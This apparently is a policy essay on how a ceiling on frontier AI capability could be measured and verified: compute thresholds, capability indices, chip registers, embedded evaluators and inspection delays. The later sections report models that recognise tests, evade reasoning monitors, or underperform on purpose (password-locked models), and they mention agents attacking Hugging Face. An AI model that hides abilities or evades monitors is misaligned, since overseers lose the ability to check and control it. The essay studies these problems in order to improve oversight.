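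Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training is finished, a model's ability to evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in that research, but doesn't name a number for any of these measures either. A limit on Anthropic's index would probably stop Anthropic first, so the proposal doesn't look like an attempt to favour the company. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on that index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, though the true gap may be smaller because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's as sold.

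### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation used in a training run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set one at 10²⁵. Crossing these thresholds brings extra duties but doesn't oblige anyone to stop. A developer can work out the figure before a run begins, and can't easily train a large model without many chips.

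Training compute tracks capability poorly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

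Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶. A law that relies on that threshold alone would still miss some very capable models.

Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, a change that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The lower threshold would help for a while, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.

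backslashN sees a bigger problem for international agreements. Some of them assume that governments need to watch only the largest clusters of chips, because nobody could build a dangerous model on a small one. If frontier models need less computation than outsiders thought, smaller clusters may already be enough.

### Benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, measures what a finished model can do, but models soon score close to the maximum. On MMLU, a widely used exam in many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A ceiling of 95% on MMLU would therefore not stop any developer from building a more capable model.

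Epoch AI's index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In outline, it gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and chooses them so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When models outgrow one benchmark, researchers can add a harder one and keep the same scale.

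The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A ceiling of 190 would be definite, at twice as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it wouldn't specify what a model with that score could do.

Scores on the index are also imprecise. Epoch AI put GPT-5.2 at 152, with a likely range of 149 to 157. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier rises by 16.6 points a year, so that range covers about six months of progress. A model's score also depends on the version of the index. Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's version and 179.4 on Anthropic's, so a promise would have to name the version as well as the number.

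Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers measure how much the model improves the novices' chances of success. A developer can set its threshold at the point where a model would help people with only basic training make biological weapons.

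These tests are useful for if-then commitments because a result points to particular safeguards. They are less useful for a ceiling on general capability, since a model could stay below the danger level on every weapons and hacking test and still be able to design its successor. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that a test can show a model is below a danger level only while the model fails it, and models now fail fewer and fewer tests. The essay suggests using unsolved problems instead, but AI models have started to solve those, so they may not work for long either.

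### How much of the research AI does

A developer could also promise to stop before AI takes over AI research, which would address recursive self-improvement directly. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

That share is hard to turn into a limit, though. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, but writing code is only part of research. Even a perfect measure of the share would be misleading, because the last few percentage points speed up research far more than the first eighty. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 5 times as fast at 80%, 10 times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%.

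It would be better to measure the speed-up itself, but asking staff isn't a reliable way to do it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, even though they believed the tools were making them faster, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Today's models are far better, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between perceived and actual speed is still a good reason to run trials like this inside AI companies.

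### Limiting research compute instead

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on ways of pacing AI, argues for capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would cover the many experiments that lead to better methods as well as the final training run. He thinks restricting which models a developer may build is the wrong approach.

Stein-Perlman's main reason is that methods keep improving under a capability ceiling. If a company stays below its ceiling for two years while its methods become three times as efficient each year, it can then get nine times as much out of the same chips. Capability could jump if the company then lifts the ceiling. He thinks the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole the methods in the meantime. A conditional ceiling also requires strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doubts that anyone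 will find such evidence soon.

Kaplan writes that total computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Limiting computation can therefore be a good way to slow research, even if computation is a bad measure of a single model.

A cap on research slows careful and careless companies equally, which is why Amodei prefers capability thresholds. A cap also needs a rule about what counts as research. If safety work is exempt, companies will be tempted to label other work as safety work, and some work fits both categories. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful.

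Like a limit on training runs, the cap would become less restrictive over time. If AI researchers got three times as much out of each experiment, a company could make the same progress with a third of the computing power. Whoever set the cap would therefore have to keep lowering it.

For a company that wants to promise to stop, the biggest drawback of a cap on research is that it has no end point. The company could always stay under the cap and still reach superintelligence, only later. Stein-Perlman is trying to buy time, and a cap may well be better than a ceiling for that. A promise to stop still needs a ceiling, but a company that adopted both would accumulate dangerous knowledge more slowly.

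### Whether any of these marks the edge of superintelligence

None of them does. Loss can't, because models nowhere near superintelligent already beat people on it. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. An older discussion of GPT-3, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, complains that a score of 0.80 on one test of prediction doesn't explain why a model with that score is useful when one at 0.90 is "largely useless".

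A capability index has a similar problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. To mark where superintelligence begins on such a scale, researchers would need to know how the best human experts score across nearly all intellectual work, and would need tasks hard enough to show that a model is far better than those experts.

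Full automation of AI research is probably the most useful landmark, because a developer that passes it might reach superintelligence quickly and with little human involvement. But a promise to stop there has to take effect earlier, because a developer learns a model's final capability only after training it. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. If the next step is about as large, and the measurement could be 5 points too low, the developer should stop about 12 points short of the level it fears. At 16.6 points a year, that is roughly nine months of progress. The developer would also have to choose the stopping point without knowing what score corresponds to full automation.

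## Whether outsiders can check that a company stays below the ceiling

Suppose the leading developers agree on a maximum score for their models, and one of them secretly exceeds it. The others will find out only if the breach leaves evidence they can see. A large data centre is almost impossible to hide, and anyone can test a released model. A model kept inside the company is much harder to detect, and a better training method may leave no physical trace.

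### Data centres and chips

Large AI data centres need permits, power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI uses this kind of evidence to estimate how much power the largest ones can draw, so outsiders usually know about a new site months before it opens. But the leading developers may already have enough chips to exceed the ceiling, and satellite photos don't show whether the chips inside a data centre are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

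A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory, which is practical because very few companies make them. Governments would look for existing chips through mandatory reports, records of power use, intelligence work and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Requesting one amounts to a public accusation, so routine visits would probably work better in an AI agreement.

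Chips also go missing through smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for one training run if each chip were an Nvidia H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

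| Chips | Power, including cooling | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 9 to 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 4 weeks | 9 to 10 months |
| 140,000 | 200 megawatts | 2 days | 3 weeks |

A register therefore doesn't have to include every chip, as long as it includes clusters of several thousand. The smuggled chips would be enough for a frontier model if one developer had them all, but they probably went to many buyers. An American company would find it hard to hide even 10,000 chips, which draw more power than 11,000 homes. It could far more easily misuse chips it is known to have.

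### What the chips are doing

To catch that, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. Under MIRI's draft, they would begin by working out whether a group of chips is running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips to do this. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the monitoring, so inspectors could visit less often.

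Outsiders can recognise pretraining fairly easily because thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable while its data centre appeared to be serving customers as usual.

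A more ambitious approach is to have the company prove which training runs it carried out. Yonadav Shavit set out a design for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can check later.
2. The developer keeps a detailed record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
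3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a recorded run. They repeat short stretches of the run to confirm that the recorded steps really produce those weights.

Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, a random sample of *n* chips would miss it with a probability of about 0.99ⁿ. For a sample of 300, that probability is about 5%, whether the company owns 100,000 chips or a million. If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 to have the same chance of catching it, but the table suggests that such small runs would take a long time.

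The design covers only chips that inspectors know about. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors need to decide how much difference to accept. Even a perfect record of a training run doesn't show how capable the resulting model is, so if the ceiling is a test score, someone has to test the model too.

None of this is ready to use against a determined cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, concludes that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checking: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and some hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

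The layers that depend on people are available now and cost little. Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, or 0.05% of the $50 billion a year that OpenAI is currently earning. The cost of the hardware is much less certain because engineers have yet to design the devices. To convince rivals, a company can also give evaluators its computing logs without waiting for special chips, but the evaluators would have to trust that the logs are complete.

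### Released models

Outsiders can test a model's capabilities within days of its release. They can't be sure the tests show everything it can do, because the company may keep its best tools to itself or have safeguards pass difficult requests to a weaker model. Still, the company would find it hard to explain away a release that was clearly above the ceiling.

This method's main weakness is that it comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because that incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo also notes that many risks depend on how a company monitors and uses its models, which nobody can learn by testing the models alone.

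### Models that recognise a test

Testing has a further problem if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

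Models have improved since then. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's safety, reports more signs that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make a reassuring test result less informative, though they don't mean that the model was deceiving its testers throughout.

Good behaviour during an obvious test is weak evidence that a model won't misbehave elsewhere. When evaluators test whether a model is below a capability ceiling, the worry is instead that it will do worse than it can, which might happen because of its own aims or because its developer trained it to.

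Car regulators have had the same trouble. Volkswagen installed software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cheating began with cars from the 2009 model year and became public in 2015, after researchers measured emissions during ordinary driving.

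Evaluators can also compare a model's test results with the work it does for the company's own staff. If a model scores like a mediocre engineer in tests but writes most of the code for its successor, something is wrong with the tests. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on the task they want to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024 on models they had taught to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability.

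That is encouraging, but those models were much weaker than today's and didn't resist. The method also requires access to the weights or help from the developer, as well as good demonstrations, which are harder to produce as models become more capable than the people testing them. Pretraining loss has an advantage here because developers measure it before reinforcement learning.

### Models that stay inside the company

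A company can use a finished model for months without releasing it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, while outsiders see only its older products. Finding such a model requires people inside the company.

METR has had the best access so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees company equipment and a place to work in its offices.

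*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models and learned when each one had become available to most of the company's employees. An evaluator with this information could tell whether staff were already using a model above the ceiling, as long as the model appeared in the company's normal records.

METR's review would be less likely to catch a secret project. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. METR's access has improved a lot since then, but two or three reviewers can't monitor a company that has hired thousands of people.

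Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. The French technology site Clubic ran a headline on METR's arrangement saying that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, correctly writes that the company has no veto over their conclusions, but it can remove the evidence for them.

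Anthropic had the power to redact METR's report and used it extensively in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted material.

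These terms may be good enough for a capability ceiling. Rivals need a short answer to a specific question, such as whether any model has scored above 190, rather than details of how a company trained its model. METR could publish that answer even if Anthropic redacted everything behind it. But rivals would then have to trust METR's judgement completely when deciding whether to abandon an agreement worth billions of dollars to them. A test that another team could repeat would help. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

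Evaluators' independence matters for the same reason. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, only free use of the company's models.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. METR's first assessment of OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may find serious problems in that run but can't rule out a breach in another. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether models work against their developers. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

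That last restriction could be a serious problem for checking a ceiling, since an employee's remark may be the first sign of a hidden model. However, Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the pilot. If OpenAI promised to stay under a ceiling and then refused to confirm that it had done so, its rivals would probably suspect that it had broken the promise.

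Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks more like contract work, because its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but an evaluator is in an awkward position when the company it evaluates might buy it.

### Auditors and what they can verify

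Auditors typically visit at intervals and compare a company's claims with its records. The auditors that companies are hiring under the White House Accord have no ceiling to check, but an outside review can still find errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research, it agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. For example, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

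Ajeya Cotra worries that people are talking about verification too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make structured safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control. If an auditor confirms that a company has taken "appropriate" precautions, the public learns only that the auditor shares the company's opinion.

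She is right about most present promises, but a good ceiling would avoid much of this difficulty. Evidence can refute a claim like "We have no model that scores above 190 on this version of the index." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes that developers state specific claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. It warns that the evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators lack staff or access, or if companies ignore the results when making decisions.

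A case from this summer shows how hard it is to check a less precise threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

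When the true figure is close to the ceiling, an honest developer and an honest evaluator can reach different answers from the same data. The parties to a joint limit should therefore agree in advance whose measurement counts and what happens when a result falls within the margin of error.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal things that never appear in the records. If 200 people knew about a secret training run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one did would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If only 20 knew, it would be 18%.

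Employees talk to each other and share loyalties and shareholdings, so their decisions about whether to report a breach aren't independent. They may also be afraid. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. California's protections are now much stronger, but they apply to staff who go to the authorities, so a rival would hear about a breach only if officials acted on the report or made it public.

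Whistleblowers are also unreliable as an early warning. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons was signed. AI companies leak much more than the Soviet military did, and their staff can change jobs freely. But the more research AI does, the fewer people need to know about a secret project. Whistleblowing could therefore become least effective around the time AI takes over the research, when outsiders most need a warning.

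### Better methods need fewer chips

Every check on hardware gets weaker as training methods improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a training run that would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s nine or ten months today would take about a month in two years.

Small clusters would eventually matter too. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 10,000 is 625 times as large, so if efficiency triples every year, 16 chips will be able to do the same job after

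ln 625 / ln 3 ≈ 5.9 years.

If efficiency grew twice as fast, by a factor of nine each year, this would take less than three years.

The problem seems to have already arisen at Anthropic, where counting chips would not have revealed why its models were improving faster. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, though with a lot of uncertainty.

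A new method is the hardest thing to observe because it may consist of an idea and a few pages of code. Inspectors can interview researchers but can't search what they know, so they could look for the method's effects instead. For example, a company could train a small model every three months, using the same amount of computation each time, while an evaluator watched. If each model was better than the last, the company's methods must have improved, and the parties could lower their hardware limits to compensate. A company could hold back its best methods from this test, so the test would work better if evaluators also had access to real training runs.

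### Proving a breach and proving there isn't one

To prove that a company has exceeded the ceiling, outsiders need only one model and a good test, because a model can't easily score above its real ability, though it can score below it. The company might argue that the test questions had leaked into the training data, so evaluators should keep some unused questions to check this.

Proving that no forbidden model exists is much harder. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a single portable drive, so nobody could find it by searching the building. Inspectors would instead have to account for the company's computation, by showing that its known chips did only permitted work and that it had no others.

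Inspections can fail badly when they cover only what has been declared, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly and correctly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but it wasn't looking for undeclared work. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at a site the agency had been visiting.

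A clean report is more reassuring when inspectors are more likely to find a hidden model. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has one. If inspectors would find it 80% of the time and they find nothing, the rival should lower its estimate to about 2% (0.02/0.92). If they would find it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 7% (0.07/0.97).

A company can have reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will. In the two-company game, when the risk of disaster was 20%, a 44% chance that the rival would hold back was enough for a company to do the same. Modest inspections could therefore be enough for companies that already partly trust each other, unless one hidden model could give its owner a permanent lead.

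### How late the warning would come

A cautious developer might stay about 12 points below a dangerous level to allow for the size of the next model and for measurement error, but that margin doesn't account for slow detection. The table estimates how far the frontier moves before outsiders learn of a breach, at Epoch AI's rate of 16.6 points a year. Only the delay for METR's review comes from a real case. The other delays are rough estimates or follow from an assumed schedule.

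| Means of checking | Delay | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly inspection of chip records, once the technology works | 1 to 2 weeks | Less than 1 point |
| Embedded evaluator who can raise an alarm immediately | About a month | 1 to 2 points |
| Published review, like METR's of Anthropic's July models | Nearly 4 months | About 5 points |
| Annual audit | Up to a year, plus time to write the report | 17 points or more |
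| Tests of released models | As long as the company keeps the model to itself | No upper limit |
| Whistleblowers | Days to many years | Unpredictable |

METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. That was quick for careful work on confidential evidence, but AI progress has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its version of the capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods. If the main estimate is right, an inspection schedule that seemed fast enough in 2024 would now allow almost twice as much progress between inspections.

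The delay would matter more if the forbidden model could do research. If the model made the company's research ten times as fast, the company would make as much progress in 113 days as it used to make in about three years. By the time a report appeared, the company might have a much more capable model than the one in the report.

Warnings could come faster without new technology. An agreement could let embedded evaluators tell a neutral body as soon as they see a score above the limit and publish their full reasoning later. Some alarms would be false, so the first response should be easy to reverse, such as suspending use of the model for a few days while a second team repeats the test.
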